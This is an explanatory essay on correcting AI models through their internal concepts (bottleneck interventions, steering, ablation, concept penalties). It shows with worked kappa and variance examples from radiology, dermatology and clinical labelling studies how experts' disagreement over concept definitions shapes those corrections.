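# Correcting a model through its concepts when experts disagree about what the concept is

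## How a model is corrected through its concepts

Concept-based correction methods change what an AI model does by acting on the properties it computes on the way to an answer. A concept here is a property that people can name and judge in an input, such as whether a lump in a scan has a "spiculated" (spiky) margin or whether a comment on a website is "toxic". If a concept has an identifiable place inside the model, a person overseeing the model can overwrite it, turn it up or down, delete it, or train the model to stop depending on it.

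Someone first has to show the model's developers what the concept is, and people rarely do this with a formal definition. Instead they supply sets of example texts or images, or concept labels, which are recorded judgements that a concept is present, absent or partly present in a case. Each person labels according to a concept definition, the written or unwritten rule they use to decide what counts. Competent people often use different rules, so two radiologists can give the same scan opposite labels. The mathematics below does not determine whose definition the correction enforces when labels conflict.

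### Activations

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, and passes them on. A layer with m neurons produces m numbers, so it maps every input to a point in m-dimensional space. In a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, the activations represent the text so far, and the vector that travels from layer to layer is called the "residual stream" (*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, 2026).

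We can split the network in two at any layer. The lower part turns the input x into an activation vector z, and the upper part (the readout, s) turns z into an answer. Developers can train the network so that each number in z stands for a named concept, or they can search the activations of an already trained network for a pattern that correlates with the concept.

### The concept bottleneck model

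The first way gives a concept bottleneck model. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, wrote it as two functions, one inside the other:

ŷ = f(g(x))

The function g maps the input x to a list of k predicted concept values, ĉ = g(x), and f maps those values to the final prediction ŷ. The prediction therefore depends on x only through ĉ.

Breast ultrasound suits this design because radiologists already work in roughly these steps. They find and measure the lesion, describe it in a standard vocabulary, and then combine the description with clinical information to assign a risk category, as *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains in detail. The vocabulary is the American College of Radiology's Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), which classifies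 a lesion's shape as oval, round or irregular and its margin as circumscribed (sharply outlined) or not circumscribed. *Post-Hoc Explainability of BI-RADS Descriptors in a Multi-task Framework* (2023) lists four types of non-circumscribed margin: indistinct, angular, microlobulated and spiculated.

*Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound* (Bunnell, Glaser and colleagues, 2024) describes a bottleneck model built on this vocabulary. The model outlines a suspected lesion, predicts five properties (shape, orientation, margin, echo pattern and the appearance of the tissue behind the lesion), and only then predicts whether the lesion is cancerous. A radiologist who disagrees with the predicted margin can change it and see a new cancer prediction.

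This model relies on particular people's definitions of its concepts at several points. The training labels came from one radiologist with eight years of experience reading such images. A second radiologist read a sample, but only so that the team could compute kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance. The team also reduced each property to two values, "suggests benign" and "suggests malignant", and counted only an oval shape as benign, so a round lesion gets the same shape value as an irregular one. This simplification is defensible, but a radiologist who later corrects the shape value has to use the team's definition.

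Researchers most often test these models on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. One crowd worker per photograph marked which attributes they saw. Koh and colleagues found these labels noisy and replaced them with a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half the crow photographs are labelled as showing black wings, they all get that label. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that the vote marks leg colour as present even in photographs that show no legs. After the vote, "present" means that the attribute is typical of the species, rather than that a worker saw it in the photograph. Both are sensible things to record, but you can't tell from a concept's name which one a model has learned.

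Sometimes no human labels the cases. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) describes a pipeline in which an AI model looks at a grid of 25 images and marks each named concept as present or absent. The concept's definition is then whatever that model learned to associate with the name.

Training can also change a concept after the labelling is over. Koh and colleagues describe three schemes: developers can train f on the human labels, train f on the predictions of an already trained g, or train both together on a weighted sum of concept errors and answer errors. Under the joint scheme, a concept's predicted values may drift from its labels where this makes the final answer more accurate.

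### Concept directions

Most models, including nearly all language models, have no bottleneck. In these models, researchers look for a concept direction, which is a vector in the space of activations along which the concept varies. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes the classic method. The user defines the concept by choosing examples, such as photographs of striped things, and collects random photographs for comparison. The user then runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier computes w · z + b from the activations z and labels the concept "present" when the result is positive. Its weight vector w, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the two sets, is the concept direction.

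A second recipe needs no classifier. It averages the activations of the positive examples, averages those of the negative examples, and subtracts:

v = mean(z⁺) − mean(z⁻)

The two recipes can give different vectors even when every label is correct. Suppose a layer has two neurons that share a random fluctuation n, perhaps from the brightness of the image, and a concept adds 1 to the first neuron. Inputs with the concept have activations (n + 1, n), and inputs without it have (n, n). The best classifier subtracts the second activation from the first to cancel n, so its weight vector is (1, −1), which is better for detecting the concept. The difference between the means is (1, 0), which is the change the concept makes to the activations.

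For correction, the second property usually matters more. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) make this argument against classifier weights in *From Hope to Safety*. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) make it for larger models in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, adding that the examples must hold other factors constant. The difference of means can also be derived from a regression that predicts the activations from the label, instead of the label from the activations. The slope of that regression is the covariance of activations and label divided by the variance of the label, and *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows that for yes-or-no labels this reduces to the difference of means.

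In language models the examples are usually pairs of prompts that differ, ideally, only in the concept. *Dialz* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025), a software toolkit for this work, lets users write the pairs by hand, load them from an earlier study's dataset, or generate them from a template. The template takes two opposite phrases, such as "filled with love" and "filled with hate", and inserts each after the words "Act as if you are extremely". *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) follows another protocol, which starts with a person's written definition of the concept. A language model turns the definition into five pairs of prompts, and each pair is combined with 100 questions, which gives 500 activation differences per layer. The pairs therefore depend on both the person's definition and the model's interpretation of it.

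Positive and negative prompts often differ unintentionally in length, syntax or answer format as well as in the concept, and *AutoLexSteer* (2026) warns that the direction may then capture those differences instead. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, add that the direction can also depend on where the activations are read, for example at the last word of a prompt or averaged over a whole answer. A direction can also shift when the examples change, even if their author's idea of the concept stays the same.

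### Four corrections

An intervention changes one concept value, for one case, in a bottleneck model. The expert replaces the predicted value ĉⱼ with a value of their own, eⱼ, and the model recomputes the answer:

ŷ′ = f(ĉ₁, …, eⱼ, …, ĉₖ)

Suppose f calculates 3 × margin + shape − 2 and converts the result to a probability with the logistic function. With a predicted margin of 0.9 (probably not circumscribed) and a shape of 0.4, the cancer probability is 75%. If a radiologist considers the margin circumscribed and changes its value to 0.01, the probability falls to 17%. A colleague who calls the same margin indistinct would leave the prediction at 75%. The size of the correction also matters. Bunnell and colleagues define a "minimal" correction, which moves a value just past the halfway point, and a "maximal" one, which moves it almost to the end of the scale. If the first radiologist instead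 makes the minimal correction, to 0.49, the probability is 47%.

That calculation involves two definitions of the concept, the one used in the training labels and the one the expert uses when correcting the model. Saralajew and colleagues describe what happens when they differ. The function f learned how to use margin scores from the training data, so if an expert means something else by "margin", f will still treat the expert's score as if it followed the training definition. The resulting change in the answer then no longer reflects the expert's judgement.

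Steering works on a direction. While the model runs, the operator adds a multiple of the concept direction to the activations h at a chosen layer:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the activations away from the concept. The model's parameters don't change, and the later layers process the shifted activations as usual. Whoever chose the examples used to compute v has defined the concept in advance for every input, so nobody judges individual cases, although the operator who picks α still decides how much of the concept is enough.

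Ablation removes the concept's part of the activations. With v scaled to length 1, the inner product ⟨z, v⟩ measures how far the activation reaches along the direction, and the correction subtracts exactly that much:

z′ = z − ⟨z, v⟩v

After this step, the rest of the network receives the same values for two inputs that differed only along v. The result again depends on the concept's definition, through the example sets, and on the recipe for finding v. In the two-neuron layer, take n = 2, so that an input with the concept sits at (3, 2) and one without it at (2, 2). Removing the difference-of-means direction sends both to (0, 2), which removes the concept. Removing the classifier's direction sends them to (2.5, 2.5) and (2, 2), which still differ. An overseer who used the classifier's direction would delete some real information but leave part of the concept in place.

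The concept penalty acts during training. Kim and colleagues had measured how much a model depends on a concept by asking how fast the output changes when the activations move a little way along v. That rate is the gradient of the readout multiplied by the direction. Dreyer and colleagues squared it and added it to the training loss:

L = L(task) + λ(∇s(z) · v)²

λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to performance on the task. If the readout is linear, s(z) = w · z + b, the penalty is λ(w · v)², which is zero exactly when the readout gives no weight to the concept direction. The activations may still encode the concept. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens résumés, which may represent an applicant's gender as long as its score does not depend on it. They also note that such a rule is "only as precise as the direction". If v comes from one group's examples of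 toxicity, the training removes the readout's dependence on what that group calls toxic, but the readout may still depend on what another group calls toxic.

### Three kinds of disagreement

When two raters give the same case different labels for a concept, the data usually contain only a 1 and a 0. The disagreement can have at least three causes.

One of the raters may have made a mistake. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an annotator who, because of tiredness or distraction, marks the claim that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is as true on one occasion and false on another. Or the case itself may be unclear. Without context, "Oh, that's just perfect" could be praise or sarcasm, so even a careful person may label it differently on different days. In ultrasound, speckle noise and low contrast make a lesion's edge similarly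 unclear.

A different definition shows another pattern. In Chew and colleagues' example, one rater always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive, another never does, and both stand by their answers when they look again. The paper expresses this as

μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

where μᵢⱼ is the label that rater i believes correct for item j, μⱼ is the reading that the population of raters shares, and δᵢⱼ is that rater's lasting departure from it. Slips and unclear cases belong to separate error terms. The equivalent in ultrasound would be two radiologists who see the same short blurred stretch on an otherwise sharp edge. One holds that a circumscribed margin must be sharp all the way round, the other tolerates a small gap, and a better scan would not bring them together.

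Two raters can disagree consistently and still define a concept the same way. Both may consider sarcasm offensive, but one may regularly miss it in comments such as "Whatever you say, boss". That rater would probably change the label once someone pointed out the tone. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* called in 2022 for a theory of what separates an error from a hard case. *VariErr NLI* (2024) offers a practical test in which raters explain their labels and later judge the explanations. A label counts as an error if the rater who gave it rejects it on review. Most collections of concept labels lack the written explanations and second round of judgments that this test needs.

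The remedy also depends on why annotators disagree. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) study labels for harmful text. They recommend better training and quality control where annotators misapplied the task, clearer wording where the policy was vague, and deliberation where people hold different values. They concede that the last two cases overlap. A ban on "offensive language" doesn't specify whether quoting such language for teaching is allowed, and whoever clarifies the wording has to take a side.

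A disputed case, one that competent raters label differently, may need only a second look or a better image. When a concept is contested, meaning that its definition is itself in dispute, someone has to decide which rule to apply. The usual ways of combining labels make that decision implicitly. If 60 of 100 raters count a quoted slur as toxic and 40 do not, a majority vote applies the 60 raters' rule. Averaging gives the quotation a label of 0.6, a degree of toxicity that may match no rater's view.

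## Measuring how far clinicians disagree, and why

How much a disputed definition matters for a correction depends on how often experts disagree about it. Measuring this requires at least two people to label the same cases independently, and a separate agreement figure for each concept. A single figure for the whole dataset isn't enough, because the same readers may agree closely on one property of a lesion and hardly at all on another, and an overseer corrects one property at a time.

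### Raw agreement and kappa

Suppose two readers, A and B, each record whether some feature is present in each of 100 skin lesions. Both say yes to 20 lesions and both say no to 60. A alone says yes to 15, and B alone says yes to 5. Their raw agreement is (20 + 60)/100, or 0.80.

Some of this agreement would arise even if they were guessing. A says yes to 35 lesions and B to 25. Two people who handed out yeses at random at those rates would both say yes 0.35 × 0.25 = 8.75% of the time and both say no 0.65 × 0.75 = 48.75% of the time, so they would agree on 57.5% of lesions. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how far the readers got beyond that level:

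κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. For A and B, the formula gives (0.80 − 0.575)/(1 − 0.575) = 0.53.

Now suppose the same two readers see 100 lesions from a clinic where the feature is rare. They disagree exactly as often as before.

| | Feature common | Feature rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 20 | 2 |
| Both say no | 60 | 78 |
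| Only A says yes | 15 | 15 |
| Only B says yes | 5 | 5 |
| Raw agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.575 | 0.784 |
| Kappa | 0.53 | 0.07 |

Kappa drops sharply because two readers who say no to nearly everything will often agree by chance, which leaves them little room to do better than chance. Clinicians sometimes find this perverse. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* explains that raw agreement is an absolute measure of how often two readers give the same label, while kappa is a relative measure that depends on both how often the readers differ and how much the cases differ from one another.

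Calculating agreement on "yes" and "no" separately makes the rare case easier to interpret. Agreement on "yes" is twice the number of joint yeses divided by the total number of yeses from both readers. It is 40/60, or 0.67, in the first clinic and 4/24, or 0.17, in the second. Agreement on "no" is similar in both, at 0.86 and 0.89. So in the second clinic the readers mostly agree on which lesions are ordinary, but a "yes" from one is weak evidence that the other would also say "yes". Someone who wants to overwrite a model's "absent" with "present" should look at the 0.17. Statisticians have also proposed a kappa adjusted for prevalence and bias, which for two labels is 2pₒ − 1. It is 0.60 in both clinics, so it doesn't show that agreement on "yes" is much lower in the second.

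Kappa also doesn't show whether disagreement is one-sided, and this limitation matters more for this subject. A said yes to 15 lesions that B rejected, while B said yes to only 5 that A rejected, which suggests that A has a lower threshold for the feature. If the 20 disputes had split evenly, kappa would have been 0.52. If all 20 had been lesions that only A accepted, it would have been 0.55. Because kappa rises slightly as disagreement becomes more one-sided, a team that publishes only kappa leaves out the best evidence that its readers use different rules.

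When more than two people read each case, researchers usually report Fleiss' kappa, which uses the share of reader pairs that agree on each case. If three of five readers say yes and two say no, 4 of the 10 pairs agree. The average of this share over all cases is pₒ. To get pₑ, the formula pools all the answers, finds the share of each label and adds up the squares of those shares. Because of this pooling, Fleiss' kappa doesn't show who gave which answer.

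Papers often describe kappa values in words. On one common scale, 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". These labels are conventions. Two experts with a "moderate" kappa may still correct a model in opposite directions on one case in five, as A and B would in the first clinic.

### The same readers, different concepts

Dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a lit magnifier that shows structures beneath the surface, gives a good picture of how uneven agreement can be. Rodríguez-Lomba, Lozano-Masdemont and colleagues (2022), in *Concordance analysis of dermoscopic features between five observers*, took 200 images from the melanoma unit of a Madrid hospital. Every lesion had a diagnosis from tissue under the microscope, and 99 were melanomas. Five observers rated the images blind. One had more than ten years of experience with dermoscopy,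 two had more than five, and two had less than five. Some of their Fleiss' kappas were:

| Feature | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| Shiny white streaks | 0.55 |
| Asymmetric structure (yes or no) | 0.49 |
| Atypical pigment network | 0.42 |
| Irregular globules | 0.38 |
| Asymmetric structure (along 0, 1 or 2 axes) | 0.36 |
| Blue-white veil | 0.35 |
| Blue-black pigmentation | 0.18 |
| Structureless brown areas | 0.05 |

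A bottleneck model could use all of these as concepts, and its interface would list them together as if they were equally reliable. But a label for "structureless brown areas" depended almost entirely on which of the five observers gave it.

The letter doesn't report raw agreement or how often each feature occurred, so rarity might account for part of that 0.05. There is some reason to doubt that it explains all of it, because structureless brown areas were common in another study. In *Exploring Small-Diameter Melanomas* (Hunziker, Abdalla and colleagues, 2023), seven dermatologists rated 40 melanomas no wider than 5 mm, and a majority saw structureless brown areas in 70% of them, though these were different lesions and all were melanomas. Hunziker and colleagues also gave their raters written descriptions of each term to reduce differences of interpretation. This is sensible but may not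 be enough, since Rodríguez-Lomba and colleagues consider blue-black pigmentation well defined in the literature, and their observers still reached only 0.18.

Clinicians tend to agree less on finer distinctions. The Madrid observers agreed more on whether a lesion was asymmetric than on how many axes the asymmetry ran along. In *Visual discrimination of screen-detected persistent from transient subsolid nodules*, which covers a type of hazy lung nodule, average agreement between pairs of readers was 64% on the type of margin and 47% on the subtype of a well-defined margin. Pathologists grading prostate cancer also agreed less on finer concepts. This is a problem for concept-based correction, because a more detailed concept lets the overseer correct the model more precisely but makes the meaning of the labels less certain.

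The kappa for a given concept changes from study to study, so a team can't look up a single figure. *Semantic CT features and differentiation model* reports Fleiss' kappas for several readers of lung scans: 0.89 for cavitation (a hollow inside the lesion), 0.51 for spiculation, and 0.27 for lobulation (a bumpy outline). In *A CT-based deep learning model for preoperative prediction*, two radiologists who read scans of early lung cancers reached 0.95 on spiculation and 0.87 on lobulation. The two studies had different patients and different numbers of readers. Kappa also depends on how the labels are distributed, not only on how often readers disagree. The two radiologists disagreed on lobulation in 9 cases and on spiculation in 12, yet lobulation has the lower kappa. The kappa formula gives a chance agreement of about 0.86 for lobulation and 0.51 for spiculation, which means that nearly all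 the tumours got the same lobulation label.

The same clinicians agree less on harder cases. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) trained five kinds of image classifier on a public collection of dermoscopic images and found 823 images that all five got wrong. If the classifiers' errors had fallen at random, three or fewer such images would have been expected. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, then viewed 190 of these hard images mixed with 80 control images that every classifier had got right. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.456 on the control images and 0.275 on the hard ones.

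The six dermatologists were naming diseases, so these figures don't measure agreement on any single concept. The mix of diseases also differed between the two groups, which alone can change kappa. Still, agreement on typical cases may not hold for the cases where a model fails, and those are the cases where someone will want to correct the model. Poor images explain part of the drop. The dermatologists had trouble with 18 of the 270 images because of blur or low quality, and such images were more common in the hard group.

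Cino and colleagues also compared the dermatologists' diagnoses with a reference diagnosis, which came from tissue for most of the hard images they could trace. Cohen's kappa between the dermatologists and the reference was 0.61 on the control images and 0.08 on the hard ones. On the hard images, the dermatologists agreed modestly with one another but hardly at all with the reference. A biopsy can reveal a diagnostic mistake that experts share, but no laboratory test can determine whether a globule is "irregular", so for many concepts the experts' agreement is the only check available.

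### What four radiologists did with the same scans

Many lung models learn their concepts from LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of 1,018 chest CT scans whose makers chose not to require the radiologists to reach a consensus. *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC) and Image Database Resource Initiative (IDRI)* (2011) describes how four experienced chest radiologists read each scan in two rounds. In the first, each worked alone and sorted lesions into nodules of at least 3 mm, smaller nodules, and other lesions of at least 3 mm. In the second, each saw their own marks alongside the other three radiologists' anonymized marks and gave a final opinion.

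Of the 2,669 lesions that at least one radiologist marked as a nodule of 3 mm or more, all four marked 928 (34.7%) as such. Unanimity among four people is a demanding standard, and kappa cannot be calculated because there is no way to count the places that all four left unmarked. Some of the disagreements may be about size, with one radiologist measuring just over 3 mm and another just under. But the radiologists gave these final opinions after seeing each other's marks, so anyone who had overlooked a nodule could have added it. The remaining disagreements are therefore probably due more to judgement than to oversight.

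How many radiologists must agree that a nodule is real affects a model's reported performance. In *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, Hulsman, Comte and colleagues (2024) counted a nodule as real if at least three radiologists had marked it, and their detector found 91% of nodules with 2.25 false alarms per scan. The detector could not find nodules marked by only one radiologist without producing far too many false alarms. They call the dispute over what counts as a nodule "ontological uncertainty", to distinguish it from uncertainty about a particular scan.

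The radiologists also rated nine characteristics of each larger nodule, including its margin, spiculation and lobulation. *Measuring interobserver disagreement in rating diagnostic characteristics of pulmonary nodule* computed a disagreement score for each characteristic. The scores ranged from 0.005 for internal structure to 0.234 for subtlety (how hard the nodule is to see). Spiculation scored 0.162, lobulation 0.194 and margin 0.223. Margin, the previous section's example of how an expert can change a cancer prediction, was therefore among the characteristics the radiologists disagreed about most.

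Part of this disagreement comes from how the ratings were recorded. The Cancer Imaging Archive, which distributes the scans, warns that the five reading sites used inconsistent rating systems for spiculation and lobulation in about 100 early cases. Two radiologists could see the same spikes in those cases and record different numbers. Anyone who trains a concept on the raw ratings without knowing this will mistake differences in recording for clinical disagreement.

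Developers can add to the problem when they simplify the ratings. *Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation* (2026) turns the five-point spiculation score into a yes-or-no label by counting 1 as absent and 2 to 5 as present. The conversion gives opposite labels to two radiologists who nearly agreed, scoring a nodule 1 and 2, and the same label to two who disagreed strongly, scoring it 2 and 5. With graded ratings, it is better to measure agreement before the conversion, using a weighted kappa that counts a one-step difference as less serious than a four-step difference.

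### Disagreement without a picture

In all these studies, unclear images could be causing the disagreement. *CUICurate* (Blake, Novak and colleagues, 2026) measured disagreement about the concept definition more directly. It uses the Unified Medical Language System, a catalogue of more than four million medical concepts, each with its own code. Software that searches patient records for, say, chronic heart failure needs a list of all the codes that should count as evidence of it. Two clinicians independently reviewed the same candidate codes for each of five conditions and decided which to include.

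| Condition | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic stroke | 93.9% | 0.87 |
| Weak pumping of the left heart chamber | 94.5% | 0.76 |
| Fluid overload | 90.2% | 0.54 |
| Poor mobility | 73.7% | 0.39 |
| Chronic heart failure | 82.3% | 0.35 |

The clinicians were deciding what a term covers, not assessing a patient or reading a scan, so apart from slips and vaguely worded codes, they were disagreeing about where the concept ends. Blake and colleagues attribute the low agreement on broad conditions such as fluid overload and poor mobility to the lack of a universally accepted boundary. For example, multiple sclerosis often makes walking hard, but recording the disease is not the same as recording that the patient has trouble walking. The clinicians eventually included some diseases of this kind under poor mobility. The language models that Blake and colleagues tested tended to leave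 them out, which is also defensible.

In the bottom two rows, the clinicians agreed more often on heart failure codes than on mobility codes, yet heart failure has the lower kappa. This reversal comes from the mix of codes in the pool, since chance agreement is about 0.73 for heart failure and 0.57 for mobility. The lower kappa alone is therefore not enough to conclude that heart failure is the vaguer concept.

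Blake and colleagues also asked whether each included code was definitive evidence for the condition or needed other information to confirm it. Kappa for this second decision ranged from 0.31 to 0.66, and was lower than for inclusion in four of the five conditions. The clinicians then resolved their disagreements by consensus, and the final lists don't show where they had disagreed.

### Finding the cause

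A low kappa doesn't show whether the readers made careless mistakes, lacked information or used different rules. Four tests that take fairly little effort can help distinguish these causes.

The most direct way to measure disagreement among clinicians is to show them the same cases twice and compare how often they contradict themselves with how often they contradict each other. In *Density homogeneity as a crucial CT indicator*, three radiologists judged twice whether small lung nodules had an even density. They changed their own answers in 60, 45 and 32 cases, and disagreed with each other in 179.

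The radiologists' inconsistency with themselves would explain fewer than half of the splits between them. Suppose the three were interchangeable, so that for a given nodule each would say "uneven" with the same probability p. One radiologist reading the nodule twice would give two different answers with probability 2p(1 − p), and three radiologists reading it once would fail to agree with probability 3p(1 − p). The expected number of splits is therefore half the total number of self-contradictions, which is (60 + 45 + 32)/2, or about 69. The observed number was 179, which suggests that the radiologists also had lasting differences in where they drew the line between even and uneven. The estimate of 69 would be too low if they remembered their first answers, because they would then look more consistent than they are. The team settled all 179 cases by consensus, and called 109 uneven and 70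 even.

Outlines of skin lesions show a similar pattern. Slides from a 2025 workshop of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) report that annotators agree more with themselves than with others, and that two annotators agree more if they use the same drawing tool or have similar skill. Annotators also agree less on malignant lesions, where mistakes do the most harm.

Breast pathology seems to be different. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists who saw the same biopsy of atypia (abnormal cells short of cancer) twice gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time, and another in which agreement on atypia across pathologists was 48%. The two studies measured agreement differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But if pathologists agree with themselves little more than with their colleagues,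 there may be no stable personal definitions to choose between, and one pathologist's labels would mostly give a team that person's random variation.

Asking readers to confirm a suspicious label is a quicker version of the same test. *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC)* describes an earlier quality check on 100 of the lung scans. Reviewers found 105 possible errors in 45 scans and sent them back to the radiologists who had made the marks, and the radiologists changed 101 of them. Both rounds of reading were already complete, so even a careful process with four experts leaves plain mistakes, which should not be treated as a rival definition of a nodule.

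### Missing information and strict raters

A second test is to give the readers whatever they were missing and see whether they still disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas looked for signs of this effect in HealthBench, OpenAI's dataset for evaluating AI answers to health questions. In the part they analysed, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements about whether an AI response met a written criterion. These judgements are similar to concept labels for properties such as appropriate hedging. Most cases had two physicians, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

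A separate group of physicians had tagged some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained. The graders disagreed in 13.2% of cases where the question had no real uncertainty, 13.4% where medicine had no clear answer, and 28.0% where the question was ambiguous or left out relevant facts. So physicians can agree that a response handles an open medical question well, but they disagree more often when they have to fill in missing facts themselves.

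This evidence comes from comparing different questions; nobody added the missing facts and asked the same physicians again. The tags also explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Adding the missing facts looks worthwhile, but most of the disagreement would probably remain.

The same dataset allows a test for strictness. Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model in which each label depends on an overall average, a constant for the physician, a constant for the criterion, and a remainder. They then compared how much each part varied:

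| Source of variation | Share of the variance in labels |
|---|---|
| Which physician graded | 2.4% |
| Which criterion applied | 15.8% |
| Everything else | 81.8% |

Only 2.4% of the variation comes from some physicians being generally lenient and others generally harsh. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points.

The 81.8% includes differences in quality between responses as well as physicians' idiosyncrasies, because labels vary from case to case even when physicians agree. The published numbers allow a rough correction. For yes-or-no labels, the variance within a case is half the probability that two graders differ. That gives a within-case variance of about 0.11 here, out of a total of 0.18. Around three fifths of the variation is therefore disagreement between physicians about the same case, and a good part of the rest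 is differences between cases that they agree on.

General leniency is also a poor measure of competing definitions, because a physician might be strict about what counts as an emergency referral and relaxed about hedging, and the two would cancel out in that physician's average. Detecting this requires a term in the model for each combination of physician and criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas tried one, and it accounted for about half of the share previously attributed to the criterion. That would be roughly 8% of the total, more than three times the effect of general leniency. The large remainder did not change. It may reflect physicians' lasting individual reactions to particular cases, or passing moods and slips. The data can't distinguish these because no physician graded the same case twice.

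Comparing two raters on a single concept doesn't require such a model. A and B disagreed on 20 lesions, of which A alone accepted 15 and B alone accepted 5. If they had the same threshold, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. So A probably has the lower threshold. But if threshold were the only difference, A would have accepted every lesion that B accepted. The five that B alone accepted must therefore come from slips or from a different idea of what the feature is. A developer can reconcile two raters by storing a graded score and letting each apply their own cut-off, but only if they rank the lesions in the same order.

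### Asking for reasons

Counts of this kind show that two experts differ consistently, and the experts can often say why. In *OpenMTB-Audit*, Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked two oncologists to explain every label they gave. The setting is the molecular tumour board, where specialists meet to match a cancer's mutations to a drug. Each test case described an invented lung cancer patient and a proposed treatment. The oncologist labelled the treatment as supported, partially supported (sound, but needing a specialist's review for this patient), unsupported, or impossible to judge for lack of information.

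The oncologists labelled 50 cases without seeing the reference labels or each other's answers. The first matched the reference on all 50. The second matched it on 34, for a kappa of 0.55. On that figure alone, the second oncologist looks like a less reliable rater. The breakdown by label suggests otherwise:

| Reference label | Second oncologist agreed |
|---|---|
| Unsupported | 19 of 20 |
| Partially supported | 8 of 10 |
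| Supported | 6 of 10 |
| Insufficient information | 1 of 10 |

This rater almost always disagreed about whether the file contained enough to decide, but almost never about a treatment that was wrong for the patient. That pattern suggests the disagreements didn't come from carelessness, which would have caused errors everywhere.

The written reasons showed which rules the oncologists were following. In seven of the 16 disputed cases, the file lacked facts such as the patient's earlier treatment or general fitness. The first oncologist followed the study's definition, which requires those facts, while the second accepted the molecular evidence alone. Three more cases concerned crizotinib, an approved drug for a particular mutation, and the answer depended on whether "supported" means approved or the best available choice. In another two, the patient was in poor general health. Under the study's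 definition, every such patient needs review, but the second oncologist considered how well people tolerate the specific drug.

These reasons also rule out a simple difference in strictness. The second oncologist applied a looser standard than the definition when facts were missing, and apparently a stricter one when a better drug might exist. Raising or lowering a single threshold would fix some of the disputes and make others worse. More information would settle the seven cases with gaps in the file, but it would leave unanswered whether a treatment can count as supported without that information.

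The sample is small, with two oncologists and 50 cases. Ashrafi and colleagues chose 30 of the cases because AI systems had disagreed about them, so disagreement is probably less common in ordinary practice. The first oncologist's perfect score shows that an independent expert can apply the written definitions as intended, but not that the definitions are right. The second oncologist's answers may be closer to how some clinicians work. Ashrafi and colleagues left the 16 disputes unresolved and published them as a finding.

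## Deciding whose definition governs

Ashrafi and colleagues could leave their 16 disputes open, but a developer who trains a correctable model usually can't. Training a concept layer requires a target value for every case, and finding a concept direction requires each example to be classed as having the concept or lacking it. The developer therefore needs a rule for combining several judgements into one, and reasonable rules often give different answers.

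### One nodule under ten rules

Suppose five radiologists rate the spiculation of a lung nodule 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5, where 1 means no spikes and 5 means marked spikes. The developer counts a rating of 3 or more as "yes".

| Rule | Result for this nodule |
|---|---|
| Written guideline | Yes or no, depending on the wording |
| One senior expert (who gave 4) | Yes |
| Majority vote | No, by 3 to 2 |
| Median rating | 2, so no |
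| Mean rating | 2.6, so no |
| Weighting by estimated reliability | 20% or 93% likely to be a yes, under two sets of reliabilities worked out below |
| Adjudication | Whatever the readers or an arbiter settle on |
| Soft label | 0.4 |
| Separate concepts | No for "spiculated, strict sense", yes for "spiculated, broad sense" |
| User's choice | Whichever definition the user picks |

The cutoff of 3 matters as much as the rule. If the developer counts 2 as "yes", as one of the lung studies in the previous section did, the majority changes to "yes" and the soft label rises to 0.6.

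With an odd number of readers, the median and the majority always give the same yes-or-no label, because the median reaches the cut exactly when more than half the readers do. The mean can give a different label. If the two readers who gave 1 had given 2, the mean would be 3.0 and the label would change to yes, although the same three readers would still say no. The mean also assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. The mean uses graded ratings well when readers share a definition and differ by small random amounts. The median is safer when a reader may have typed 5 by mistake instead of 1.

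### Votes and discussions

Majority vote corrects individual mistakes well when readers share a definition. If each of five readers is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats this kind of labelling as an election, and the comparison also shows where majority vote stops working. When readers use different definitions, adding readers only gives a more precise measure of which definition has more supporters. This disadvantages the people whose definition lost, and they can't tell from the finished dataset that there was a dispute.

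Majority voting also counts every rater equally, regardless of expertise. In *AI-assisted assessment of bowel preparation from patient-generated images for pre-procedure triage*, a faculty surgeon, a surgical resident and a medical graduate student rated 1,018 images under a written guideline. All three agreed on 47.2% of the images. A two-of-three majority decided another 52.7%, so the resident and the student could outvote the surgeon.

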